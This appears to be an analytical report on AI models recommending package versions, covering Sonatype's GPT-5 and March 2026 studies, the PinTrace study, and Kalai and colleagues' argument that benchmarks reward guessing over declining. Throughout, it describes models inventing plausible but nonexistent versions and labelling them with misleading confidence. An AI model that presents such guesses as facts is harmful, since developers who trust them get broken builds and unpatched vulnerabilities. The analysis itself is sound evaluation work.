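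Nonexistent versions cause more trouble when a tool changes many dependencies at once, because one missing version can stop the whole installation. If each recommendation had an independent 27.76 percent chance of naming a nonexistent version, the chance that all the versions in a ten-dependency update exist would be 0.7224 to the power of ten, or 3.9 percent. On average, nearly three of the ten would not exist.

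The independence assumption is too simple. GPT-5's errors may cluster in particular packages, in which case more batches would have no errors and others would have many. Version ranges would also let some installations succeed that would otherwise fail. But the calculation shows why an error rate that is tolerable for one question can make unattended upgrades impractical.

Invented version numbers are only one reason that model-chosen versions fail to install. In an independent test, Wang and colleagues tried to install the packages for each of 1,000 tasks, using the versions given in the models' code comments. Installation failed in 124 tasks for GPT-5.4 and in 472 for Qwen3-235B. Depending on the model, 84 to 249 of the failures came from packages with conflicting requirements. Others came from old releases that needed a component Python has since removed. A registry check would catch an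 invented version but neither of these problems.

Even correct recommendations take time to check, because a cautious team has to look up every version. SecurityBrief US, reporting on Sonatype's March study, lists this work along with the time spent discarding bad advice and the extra tokens a model may use. Sonatype also mentions wasted AI spending and developer time. Neither reports measured hours or dollars for invented versions alone.

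Repeated failures can also make developers distrust the tool. If more than a quarter of an upgrade tool's proposals name versions that don't exist, a team may reasonably start to ignore its proposals, including correct ones that would fix security flaws, leaving those flaws in place.

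## Why a model produces unpublished versions, and what its confidence is worth

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. That text includes manifests, changelogs and forum posts, so the model learns which version numbers tend to appear near which package names, but it does not contain a list of software releases. It also learns what version numbers look like in general, and it can use either kind of knowledge to answer a question like Sonatype's.

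Suppose a model has to recommend an upgrade from Fastify 5.6.1 and its training data contains nothing later. Under semantic versioning, the next release would normally be 5.6.2, 5.7.0 or 6.0.0. A model trained on thousands of projects' release histories can produce any of these numbers even though none of those Fastify releases is in its training data, and a reader can't tell such a guess from a remembered version by looking at it. Whether the version exists depends on what Fastify's maintainers published.

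### Patterns and arbitrary facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of such errors. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which made GPT-5. The paper distinguishes patterns, which a model can learn from examples, from arbitrary facts, which it can't. Spelling follows patterns, and current models rarely misspell words. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a thousand other people's, because birthdays are arbitrary.

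Their proof compares two tasks, producing an answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that is bad at judging must also produce errors. For a pretrained model, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *m* is how often the model misjudges answers when half of them are valid and half are random errors. *V* is the number of plausible answers that are valid, and *E* is the number that are wrong. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a stranger's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is close to zero. If the model can judge dates no better than chance, *m* is near one half, and nearly all the dates it produces will be wrong.

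A second result is that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get facts wrong that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday.

The distinction Kalai and colleagues draw between patterns and arbitrary facts fits software versions well, though they don't discuss them. The form of a version number is a pattern, but whether a particular release exists is closer to an arbitrary fact. A popular release may appear in thousands of files, while a recent release of an obscure library may appear in one or none.

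But the formula can't predict Sonatype's 27.76 percent. A birthday has one right answer, while Sonatype's registry check accepted any published version, and some packages have dozens. GPT-5 could have passed by naming an old release it reliably recalled. The formula also describes a model straight after pretraining, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 further before releasing it.

### How often ten models invented a version

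Wang and colleagues measured the error independently in May 2026. They built a collection called PinTrace from 1,000 programming questions in a January 2026 copy of Stack Overflow. Every question had an accepted answer with valid Python syntax and at least one outside library. The researchers sampled the questions so that a few popular libraries would not dominate, and the collection covers 267 libraries. It leans towards older questions, with 313 from 2020 and 40 from 2025.

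Each of the ten models answered every question once in each format, for a total of 20,000 answers. The researchers then compared the versions with PyPI's release history as of February 2026.

In the comment format, the models used outside libraries 26,691 times, so the 2,998 invalid entries make up 11.23 percent of those uses. Of the invalid entries, 2,757 were plausible version numbers for real packages, though a few may be releases that were later withdrawn.

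The 11.23 percent is a share of all library uses, including those where the model gave no version. A developer looking at a version number needs the share of stated versions that are invented. The study's results for the individual models imply that they stated a version about 19,990 times, so the 2,757 invented versions are 13.8 percent of stated versions.

The table gives the rate for each model as a share of the versions it stated. It includes a small number of errors in package names.

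| Model | Library uses with a version | Invalid share of those versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.9 percent | 10.1 percent |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3 percent | 13.9 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2 percent | 16.6 percent |
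| Qwen3-235B | 62.3 percent | 16.8 percent |
| Llama-4-Scout | 57.9 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8 percent | 20.6 percent |

Qwen3-30B has the lowest error rate of the ten models as a share of all library uses, at 7.3 percent, but the highest as a share of stated versions, because it left out the version almost three times in four. The three models that omitted versions most often also had the highest error rates among the versions they did state, so there is no sign that they were skipping the ones they would have got wrong.

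Part of the manifest format's apparent advantage can come from how versions are counted. When a model listed a package without a version, Wang and colleagues' software filled in the latest PyPI release, which necessarily exists, so a rate over all library uses counts each omission as a valid version. GPT-5.4 omitted the version for about 94 percent of the packages in its manifests, so it could score about 94 percent by that measure even if every version it stated were invented.

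The study defines its validity rate in two ways, as a share of all library uses and as a share of stated versions. The published percentages fit the second definition, which leaves out uses with no stated version. Combined across the ten models, they imply that about 3 percent of the versions stated in manifests were invalid, compared with about 14 percent in comments. But the models stated a version for fewer than a third of the packages in their manifests, and those versions may have been easier to get right.

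### OpenCV 4.8.0 and numpy 2.2.5

The usual numbering pattern can mislead a model about a package that numbers its releases differently. Python version numbers usually have three parts, but opencv-python's have four, and the models that recommended version 4.8.0 got the first three right and left out the fourth. People discussing the library probably shorten the number too, which would put the incomplete form into the training data. Qwen3.5-397B made this mistake 14 times, nearly as often as MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to something the models' training data has in common, since models from different companies make it.

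Continuing a pattern can also produce a real version. The numpy developers released version 2.2.5 in April 2025, yet six of the ten models recommended it despite having training cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extended the sequence of earlier releases and arrived at a number the developers later used. A registry check in March 2025 would have rejected this recommendation, even though the version was available by May.

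For four of the six models, this conclusion depends on a doubtful training cutoff. Their developers had not published one, so the researchers asked the models, whose answers about their own training can be wrong. Kimi-K2.5's answer was April 2024, although it came out in January 2026. If its training data runs past April 2024, it may have reproduced numpy 2.2.5 from that data. Llama-4-Scout is better evidence, since it has a published cutoff of August 2024 and came out on 5 April 2025.

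Models in PinTrace rarely named versions newer than their cutoff. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B named none, and the highest share for any model was 3.75 percent. These figures do not count any versions from before the cutoff that a model guessed correctly by chance.

### Why the versions are often old

The models in PinTrace mostly named old versions. In the comment format, each model's median version was between 9 and 31 months older than its cutoff. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest stated cutoff, January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. Several of these gaps are based on cutoffs that the models reported themselves.

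Wang and colleagues say models choose older versions because more text mentions them. A release that is years old appears in far more tutorials and manifests than one from the last months before a cutoff. A newer cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee newer recommendations. Model size made little difference in the one close comparison the study allows. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B have the same stated cutoff, and their median versions date from March and May 2023.

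The difference in task may be one reason GPT-5 did so much worse in Sonatype's test than the models in PinTrace. When a model writes new code, it can use a well-known old version, which nearly always exists. Sonatype gave GPT-5 the version a company was already running and asked for an upgrade. If that version was recent, the well-known releases were all older, and recommending one would have been a downgrade. GPT-5 could then repeat the current version or name a higher number, which was more likely to be a guess. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the task contributed.

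### Why a model guesses instead of declining

A model that lacks a fact could say so. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of model quality work against this. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model's claim that version 5.7.0 exists has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining, naming the version earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns zero. Guessing scores better on average however small the chance of being right. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors a model that guesses over an equally knowledgeable one that declines when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined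 ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. The guess with a 30 percent chance would then average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so declining would be better.

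The same researchers later tested GPT-5 and three other models on 4,326 factual questions (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). GPT-5 answered 49 percent correctly. The published scores imply that it answered about 44 percent wrongly and declined only about 7 percent. Its net score, which subtracts the wrong answers from the correct ones, was 0.05. Telling GPT-5 in the question that declining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, raised its net score to 0.18. But when the credit for declining rose to 0.75 or 0.9 points, all four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

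Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed. On the original questions, which stated no scoring rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent and its correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. A test that counts only correct answers would therefore score the less reliable method higher. Asking twice might also catch some invented versions, though probably not one that recurs as regularly as opencv-python 4.8.0.

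These were general knowledge questions, so the percentages don't carry over to software versions. The experiment also varied the instructions and scoring but not the training, so it shows that common tests reward guessing without measuring how much those tests contributed to GPT-5's habits. Developers can train models to be cautious even when tests reward guessing. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions than OpenAI's older o4-mini and made far fewer errors, although o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Sonatype's later study found that newer models advised no change more often.

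Sonatype's prompt required GPT-5 to name a specific version, much like a test that gives no credit for declining to answer. GPT-5 could express doubt only in its explanation and its confidence label.

### What the confidence labels predicted

Sonatype's counts for each confidence label make it possible to test whether GPT-5's labels were informative.

| Confidence | Answers | Share of all answers | Nonexistent versions | Error rate |
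|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 3.7 percent | 23 | 1.69 percent |
| Medium | 23,463 | 63.6 percent | 4,504 | 19.20 percent |
| Low | 12,048 | 32.7 percent | 5,708 | 47.38 percent |

Low-confidence answers were 28 times as likely as high-confidence ones to name a nonexistent version. The high-confidence error rate is based on only 23 errors but is still fairly precise, with a 95 percent range of about 1.1 to 2.5 percent if the answers are independent.

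The confidence labels are less useful for sorting good answers from bad, because so few answers are labeled high confidence. In a random pair of one valid and one invented version from Sonatype's results, the valid version has the higher label about 45 percent of the time and the invented one about 11 percent. Otherwise, the two labels are the same.

A team could still filter answers by label and accept only those above a certain level. The next table shows what the team would keep and lose.

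| Answers accepted | Number kept | Nonexistent versions among them | Valid answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36,870 | 27.8 percent | 0 |
| High and medium | 24,822 | 18.2 percent | 6,340 |
| High only | 1,359 | 1.7 percent | 25,299 |

Accepting only high-confidence answers removes nearly all the errors, but it also removes 95 percent of the valid answers. The tool would then make no recommendation for more than 96 of every 100 dependencies. Accepting medium-confidence answers as well keeps about two thirds of the recommendations, but almost one in five of those still names a version that doesn't exist. If the errors were independent, an update using ten of those recommendations would have about a 13 percent chance of containing no nonexistent versions. With ten high-confidence answers, the chance would be about 84 percent.

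Whether a medium-confidence answer is worth using depends on how much harm an error does. There were 58 valid versions for every invented one in the high-confidence group, 4.2 in the medium group and 1.1 in the low group. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a team should accept medium-confidence answers only if an invented version does less than 4.2 times as much harm as a valid one does good. The harm may be well below that limit if a developer sees an error message at once and corrects it in a minute, but far above it if an unattended process stops overnight.

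Looking up each version in the registry would filter out this error better than the confidence labels do. It would reject the 10,235 nonexistent versions and keep all 26,635 valid ones. The labels are mainly useful where a lookup is impossible, or as a warning about how little information the model has.

Sonatype has not published definitions of high, medium or low confidence, so it is hard to say whether GPT-5 was overconfident. Being right 81 percent of the time is reasonable if "medium" means "probably right", but the label is misleading if a developer takes it to mean "safe to install". It is also unclear what the confidence refers to. The prompt raised the possibility of newer releases, so GPT-5 might give a low label to a version that certainly exists because a better one may have appeared since. Some of the 6,340 valid answers with low confidence could be of this kind, in which case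 the label was appropriate.

### Sonatype's claim about high confidence

GPT-5 usually attached some doubt to the nonexistent versions it recommended. In Sonatype's table, only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions, or 0.22 percent, had the high-confidence label, while 56 percent had the low one. In the same chapter, Sonatype describes ungrounded AI making dangerous mistakes "with high confidence" as the most alarming finding, but its figures for nonexistent versions show the opposite. GPT-5 claimed high confidence so rarely that overuse of the label can't explain why 27.76 percent of its recommendations named versions that don't exist.

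The claim makes more sense as a description of how the answers look. An invented version number is as specific as a real one, and nothing in it shows that the model was guessing. If an upgrade tool displays the version without the label, the developer loses the warning. That would be a fault in how the tool presents the answer, and showing the label could correct it.

Sonatype may instead have meant other errors, because its next sentences are about hijacked packages and "protestware", software whose authors have added political messages or actions. It also reports 345 components for which GPT-5's advice made security worse. GPT-5 could have labeled these recommendations high confidence, but Sonatype has not published a breakdown by confidence level. Most of them wouldn't appear as errors in the confidence table, which records only whether a version exists.

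That limit also applies to the chapter's statement that GPT-5 was 98 percent accurate when it expressed high confidence. The figure means that 1,336 of 1,359 recommended versions existed. They could still be years old, incompatible with the project or vulnerable, as many of the real versions in PinTrace were. Sonatype takes the 98 percent as a sign that modern models reason soundly and only lack current information, but checking whether a version exists does not test how well a model reasons about which upgrade to choose.

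The high-confidence recommendations may also have been easier to get right than the rest. If GPT-5 tended to use the high label when it advised keeping the current version, or when a package's last release came out long before the training cutoff, those answers would almost always name a version that exists. Sonatype has not reported how many answers of either kind had the high label, so the 1.69 percent error rate may not apply to a high-confidence recommendation to install a new version.

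## Newer models invent fewer versions and more often advise no change

In March 2026 Sonatype repeated its test with newer models. The best of them invented a version in about one in 16 answers, compared with about one in four for GPT-5 and two other earlier models. The newest models also advised developers to keep their current version about twice as often. In its blog post *Grounded Intelligence Is Key to Safe AI Software Development at Scale*, Sonatype concluded that models were becoming more cautious, not smarter, but its own figures suggest that caution is only part of the explanation.

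### The March 2026 study

Sonatype tested seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. They were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Sonatype gave each model the same list of about 37,000 packages and current versions, drawn from the summer 2025 scans behind the January study. The models made about 258,000 recommendations in total.

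All seven models received the same prompt, which again asked for a version, a confidence label and a short rationale. None of them could look anything up. Because the questions were identical, the study shows differences between models much more reliably than any comparison of Sonatype's work with other research could.

However, the models may have run at different levels of reasoning effort. Where reasoning effort could be set, Sonatype used each model's default, which it described as "often medium". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the default for GPT-5.2 as no reasoning, and Anthropic lists the default for Opus 4.6 as high. In January, Sonatype had run GPT-5 at medium. If it kept to the defaults in March, these settings could explain some of the differences between models.

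The sample size is also slightly unclear. In the PDF edition of the study, Sonatype mentions adding about 10,000 components to the evaluation set but describes the same application sample and total of about 37,000. The remark appears beside a comparison of security scores, so it may apply only to that comparison.

Sonatype's press release is dated 24 March 2025, which must be a mistake for 2026, because Anthropic did not release Opus 4.6 until February 2026. Williams (2026) reported the results on 25 March 2026 in *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades*.

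### How much the rates changed

Sonatype reported that the rate of nonexistent versions was around one in four for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and one in 16, or about 6 percent, for the best model, which it did not name. No-change recommendations rose from about 17 percent for the earlier models to about 33 percent for the newest generation (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro). Sonatype's charts have no numbers on their bars, so the results for most models are available only as rounded figures in the text.

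These figures are enough for a rough breakdown of 100 answers. The last row comes from subtracting the other two from 100.

| Type of answer | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version | 17 | 33 |
| Change to a version that does not exist | 25 | 6 |
| Change to a version that exists | 58 | 61 |

The earlier models proposed a change in 83 of 100 answers, and 25 of those changes, or about 30 percent, named a nonexistent version. The newest models proposed 67 changes, and 6 of them, or about 9 percent, named a nonexistent version. A developer who gets a new version number from one of the newest models is therefore much less likely to find that it doesn't exist.

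These are all calculations from rounded figures. The column for the newest models combines the best model's error rate of 6 percent with a no-change rate for the whole group, and the other two new models may have invented versions more often. The no-change rate may be a little below 33 percent, because the last labelled mark on the PDF edition's chart of that rate is 30.

### Whether caution explains the fall

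According to Sonatype, the newest models "didn't learn which versions actually exist" and only became more likely to recommend the current version when uncertain. If so, the table should show no-change answers replacing invented versions.

No-change answers rose by 16 per 100. Even if every one of them replaced an invented version, the number of invented versions would have fallen only from 25 to 9 per 100. It fell to 6, so the remaining 3 per 100, or about 1,100 answers across the whole sample, must have become recommendations for versions that exist.

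A three-point gap is small enough for rounding to matter. If one of the new models had an error rate of 9 percent and a no-change rate of 33 percent, more frequent no-change advice could account for its whole improvement. But the model would have to recommend no change only where it would otherwise have invented a version, and models' estimates of their own uncertainty are unlikely to be that accurate.

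GPT-5's confidence labels allow a rough estimate of the effect of extra caution. In the January study, 47 percent of its low-confidence answers named nonexistent versions. Replacing 16 of every 100 answers, chosen at random from the low-confidence group, with no-change advice would remove about 8 invented versions and lower the rate from 25 percent to about 17 percent. The reduction would be larger if many of the low-confidence answers already advised no change, since the errors would then be concentrated in the rest. If the replaced answers were instead chosen at random from all proposed changes, the rate would drop only to about 20 percent.

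So either the newest models are far better than GPT-5 at detecting when they are about to make a mistake, or they name real versions in many cases where earlier models invented one. Either would be an improvement, and the second would contradict Sonatype's claim.

Sonatype also didn't count how often models cautiously recommended a version they could name reliably instead of guessing at a newer one. Suppose an application uses version 3.2.0 of a library, and two models can reliably name 3.4.1 but nothing later. One might guess 3.6.0, while the more cautious one recommends 3.4.1, even though a newer version may exist. Sonatype would record the cautious answer as a valid upgrade, although both models have the same information about the library. The release dates of the recommended versions would show how common this was, but Sonatype has not published them.

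### Later training data

The newest models may also have done better because their training data covered more of the releases in the sample. The table compares each company's earlier model with its newest one.

| Company | Earlier model | Training data ends | Newest model | Training data ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | September 2024 | GPT-5.2 | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | By February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 |
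| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 |

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5 but does not list Sonnet 3.7, so the date for Sonnet 3.7 is an upper limit based on its release month. The training data may also include little from the last months before a cutoff. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025, three months before the end of the training data.

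OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* gives the model's training cutoff as 31 August 2025, the last day of Sonatype's scanning period, so the training data could include almost any version the companies were using. GPT-5's cutoff was eight to eleven months before the scans.

More recent training data could also increase the number of no-change answers. Suppose that in August 2025 an application already used a library's latest release, 4.2.0, which came out that March. GPT-5's training data ended before that release, so the model might guess that 4.3.0 was the next step. GPT-5.2 could have learned from months of manifests that mention 4.2.0 and no later version, and correctly advise no change. Sonatype would then record one fewer invented version and one more no-change answer. It attributes that pattern to caution, but in this case the cause would be newer training data.

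Google's models are the best evidence against this explanation. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) give the same cutoff, January 2025. Yet Sonatype reports that Google's newer model, like those of the other two companies, invented fewer versions and more often advised no change, so a later cutoff can't be the reason. But Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro is a new model, not a modified version of an earlier one, so it could still recall the same period better. Google may have trained it on more text about software, or the model may have retained more from such text.

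A later cutoff doesn't guarantee fewer invalid versions in other tasks either. Wang and colleagues tested models on writing new Python code. Qwen3.5-397B, with a self-reported cutoff of January 2026, had a higher share of invalid versions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff is a year earlier. Training data from 2025 probably matters more in Sonatype's test, since a model writing new code can use a well-known old release.

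Sonatype is not entirely consistent about training data. In its blog post, it dismisses "refreshing training data" as a way to close the gap with its own method, but it also attributes differences in the number of vulnerabilities that models leave behind partly to how recently developers trained the models.

Sonatype could test these explanations with data it already has, for example by comparing GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 only on packages whose latest release came out before October 2024. Both models could have learned about every version of those packages, so if GPT-5.2 still invented far fewer versions, its later cutoff would not be the reason. Later training data would be the likely cause if the improvement appeared mainly in packages with releases between the two cutoffs.

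To measure the role of caution, Sonatype would need to do a new run using only packages that have a newer release, and tell each model not to recommend the current version. If the newest models then invented versions about as often as the earlier ones, Sonatype's explanation would be right. If their error rate stayed near 9 percent, the newest models would have more accurate information about which versions exist.

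### Why the models advised no change

Sonatype asked the models for a rationale with every recommendation and found five common reasons for keeping the current version.

| Reason | Sonatype's examples |
|---|---|
| The package is obsolete and has a named replacement | cx-Oracle (replaced by python-oracledb), Hystrix (replaced by Resilience4j) |
| The package is mature and has had no new release for months or years | object-keys, Brotli, sniffio |
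| The current version is close to the model's training cutoff | jackson-annotations 2.19.0, Flask 3.1.1 |
| The package is obscure and the model has little data about it | IBM WebSphere SPI packages, image-ssim |
| New versions appear too fast for training data to keep up | mypy-boto3 packages, openai, langsmith |

Only the last three of these reasons are about uncertainty. For a mature package with no newer release, keeping the current version is the right answer. For an obsolete package, a newer version may bring little benefit, and the useful advice is to move to the replacement. Sonatype's answer format had a field for a version but none for a different package, so a model could mention the replacement only in its rationale.

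Sonatype did not report how often each reason occurred, so the 33 percent figure is hard to interpret. A rise in correct answers about mature packages would be good news, while a rise in answers about obscure ones would fit Sonatype's account. The rationales are also weak evidence of why a model gave an answer, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the version number.

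A model's advice can be sensible even when the model is uncertain. If it says that Flask 3.1.1 is the newest version it can confirm, the developer should check the registry for a later one. But if an upgrade tool displays only the version number, the developer can't tell whether the model ruled out a newer version or was unsure whether one exists.

### The security cost of staying put

Between 93 and 95 percent of no-change recommendations were for components without known vulnerabilities. In these cases, keeping the current version left no known vulnerability in place and avoided the risk of breaking changes. The study doesn't give the share of vulnerable components in the whole sample, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to the models. If that share was about 6 percent, as it was among the no-change recommendations, the models were no better than chance at choosing which components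 to leave unchanged.

About 12,200 of the 37,000 components, or one third, received no-change answers. The remaining 5 to 7 percent of those answers left roughly 600 to 850 vulnerable components in place. Sonatype counted 800 to 900 Critical and High vulnerabilities in the no-change answers of each of the most cautious models. The two figures are compatible because one component can have several vulnerabilities.

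Three examples from the PDF edition show what such advice can mean:

- **Next.js 15.3 to 15.5**, a framework for building websites, had a flaw that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Four of the seven models recommended no change. Sonatype recommended version 16.1.5, a new major version that could require changes to existing code.
- **Apache Tika's core library, up to version 3.2.1**, extracts text from documents and had a flaw that attackers could exploit with a specially made PDF. Four models advised no change, although Sonatype listed 3.2.2 as a fix.
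- **deepdiff, up to version 8.6.0**, compares data in Python programs and had a flaw that allowed attackers to run their own code. Three models advised no change. The fix was in 8.6.1, which is only a patch release away from 8.6.0.

Sonatype measured vulnerabilities with data from February 2026, at least five months after the latest training cutoff among the models studied. The Next.js flaw became public only in December 2025, so none of the models could have learned about it in training. The advice was dangerous by the time Sonatype evaluated it, but the cause was missing information rather than poor judgement.

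Sonatype concludes that cautious models retain more vulnerabilities. It found nearly twice as many in the newest models' no-change answers as in those of earlier generations, mostly because the newest models gave nearly twice as many no-change answers. The share of those answers that concerned vulnerable components stayed about the same.

The comparison also leaves out some of the harm earlier models did. When a model recommends a nonexistent version of a vulnerable component, the old version usually stays in use. Sonatype counts these cases as leaving the vulnerability in place elsewhere in the study, but excludes them from its figures for no-change advice. When Sonatype applied every recommendation, including upgrades, the newest models left fewer Critical and High vulnerabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

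One disadvantage of no-change advice is that it produces no error. An invented version fails to install, which prompts the developer to look for another release, but a developer who follows advice to keep a vulnerable version sees a working build and has no reason to look further.

Some of the remaining vulnerabilities were unavoidable because some packages have no safe release to move to. Sonatype estimates that its own upgrade method would have removed more than half, and often 70 to 90 percent, of the Critical and High vulnerabilities that each model left in place by advising no change. That estimate depends on Sonatype's own vulnerability data and on teams accepting breaking changes where the method requires them.

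### How far Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed

Sonatype also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both advised no change for 356 components with a Critical or High vulnerability. Opus 4.6 alone gave that advice for another 247, and Gemini 3 Pro alone for another 180.

Opus 4.6 advised no change for 603 components, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 536. Sonatype says most of these recommendations overlap, and the shared components make up 59 percent of Opus 4.6's total and 66 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. But at least one of the models advised no change for 783 different components, and both did so for only 45 percent of those.

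Some overlap would occur by chance. If each model advised no change for a third of all vulnerable components, as it did for components in general, the sample would contain about 1,700 vulnerable components. Two models choosing independently would then both advise no change for about 190 of them. The actual overlap is 356, nearly twice that, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, although Sonatype's published data cannot confirm the one-third assumption.

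Sonatype takes the overlap as evidence that both models fail because they lack live data. But both models may have learned from the same public text that a package was obsolete or rarely updated. Some of the 356 components may also have had no safe upgrade, in which case both models were right. Sonatype did not report how many of the shared cases had a fix.

The differences between the models may be more useful to developers. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a different version for 41 percent of the vulnerable components that Opus 4.6 left unchanged. A team that asked both models could check the packages on which they disagreed. It would still miss the 356 components on which the models agreed, and Gemini 3 Pro's alternative might be vulnerable or nonexistent.

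### Models released since the study

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Sonatype's test with models newer than Opus 4.6. The closest measurements come from other tasks, such as the code-comment test by Wang and colleagues, in which three commercial models from February and March 2026 still gave invalid versions 9 to 14 percent of the time. Sonatype's figure of about 9 percent for proposed changes is similar, but its packages and questions were too different for a direct comparison.

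Across the five models in Churilov's results for package names, answering fewer questions was not associated with greater accuracy in the remaining answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined or gave no usable code for 19 percent of programming questions, compared with 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, yet it invented a slightly higher share of the package names it did give. GPT-5.4-mini left the most questions unanswered and had the highest share of invented names.

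Reusing Sonatype's component list would also make the test easier for later models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data up to January 2026, five months after the last scan. That data could include the versions the companies were using and many later releases, so a low error rate might be weak evidence of how well the model handles software published after its cutoff. A fair comparison with GPT-5 would need new scans, taken about as long after Opus 4.7's cutoff as the 2025 scans were after GPT-5's.

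## Versions that exist but are unsafe

A version can exist in the registry and still contain a serious flaw or malware. Sonatype's Brian Fox calls this the "scarier" kind of bad recommendation. Unsafe versions install normally, and developers may not notice the problem until somebody scans the application or attacks it.

Sonatype's January study also estimated how much safer applications would become if developers followed GPT-5's advice. It compared that advice with always taking the newest release and with Sonatype's own methods for choosing versions.

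### How the security score works

Sonatype gives each version a security score from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect. The score depends on the version's most severe vulnerability and its number of distinct vulnerability types. Sonatype takes the logarithm of the number of types, so each additional type matters less than the one before. Sonatype has not published the full formula.

For each application, Sonatype adds up the scores of the vulnerable components before and after the upgrades:

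gain = (total after − total before) ÷ total before × 100 percent

In Sonatype's example, an application that goes from 450 points to 614 gains 36.4 percent. The published results are averages over 856 applications.

Applications with very low starting scores can dominate an average of percentage gains, because a percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score. If one application goes from 10 points to 55 and another from 60 to 90, their gains are 450 and 50 percent. The average gain is 250 percent, but their combined score only slightly more than doubles, from 70 to 145.

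The gain also leaves out components that had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so it stays the same when a model moves one of them to a vulnerable version.

### GPT-5 compared with other strategies

Sonatype compared GPT-5 with four rules for choosing a version. Three of the rules are Sonatype's own and use a "version score" that Sonatype does not define.

| Strategy | Version chosen | Mean security gain | Median hours per application |
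|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | The model's recommendation from memory | 120.4 percent | 192 |
| No Breaking Changes | Highest version score without breaking changes | 258.4 percent | 58 |
| Latest | Most recently published | 267.1 percent | 314 |
| Best | Highest version score, even with breaking changes | 306.7 percent | 196 |
| Hybrid | The No Breaking Changes choice if its security score is 100, otherwise Best | 327 percent | About 150 |

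Sonatype did not publish hours for Hybrid. The figure in the table comes from its statement that Hybrid costs 2.1 times less than Latest.

Following GPT-5's advice would have more than doubled the average application's score. Following Latest would have raised it by more than twice as much, using only the registry's public list of releases. That closes 71 percent of the gap between GPT-5 and Hybrid, Sonatype's most secure strategy, so by Sonatype's own measure, most of the security that GPT-5 missed was available without Sonatype's vulnerability data. The data on breaking changes affects the estimated labour more than the security, because No Breaking Changes is nearly as secure as Latest and takes less than a fifth of the time.

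Invented versions explain only part of GPT-5's poor result. In its March study, Sonatype treated an invented version as no change. If it did the same in January, and the errors were spread evenly, the 72 percent of recommendations that named real versions would have averaged a gain of about 167 percent, still 100 percentage points below Latest. GPT-5 must often have named a real version that was less secure than the newest one, or advised no change.

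Sonatype describes Best as giving the "highest security improvement overall", but Hybrid's security gain is 20 percentage points higher. Best should have the highest gain if it selects for security alone, so the version score must include something else, and Best sometimes skips a version with a perfect security score.

GPT-5's advice made security worse for 345 components, because the newer version had more vulnerabilities than it fixed or attackers had compromised it. This is about 0.9 percent of all answers, or 1.3 percent of those that named a real version. Sonatype does not give the same count for Latest, which can also move a project to a newer release with more flaws, so it is hard to say whether the 345 cases resulted from poor recommendations or the ordinary risk of upgrading.

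### How Sonatype estimated the cost

The hours in the table depend on which of four groups Sonatype put each upgrade in: 0 to 5 breaking changes, 6 to 20, 21 to 100, or more than 100. When Sonatype had no data on breaking changes, it used the version number, placing patch releases in the first group, minor releases in the second and major releases in the third.

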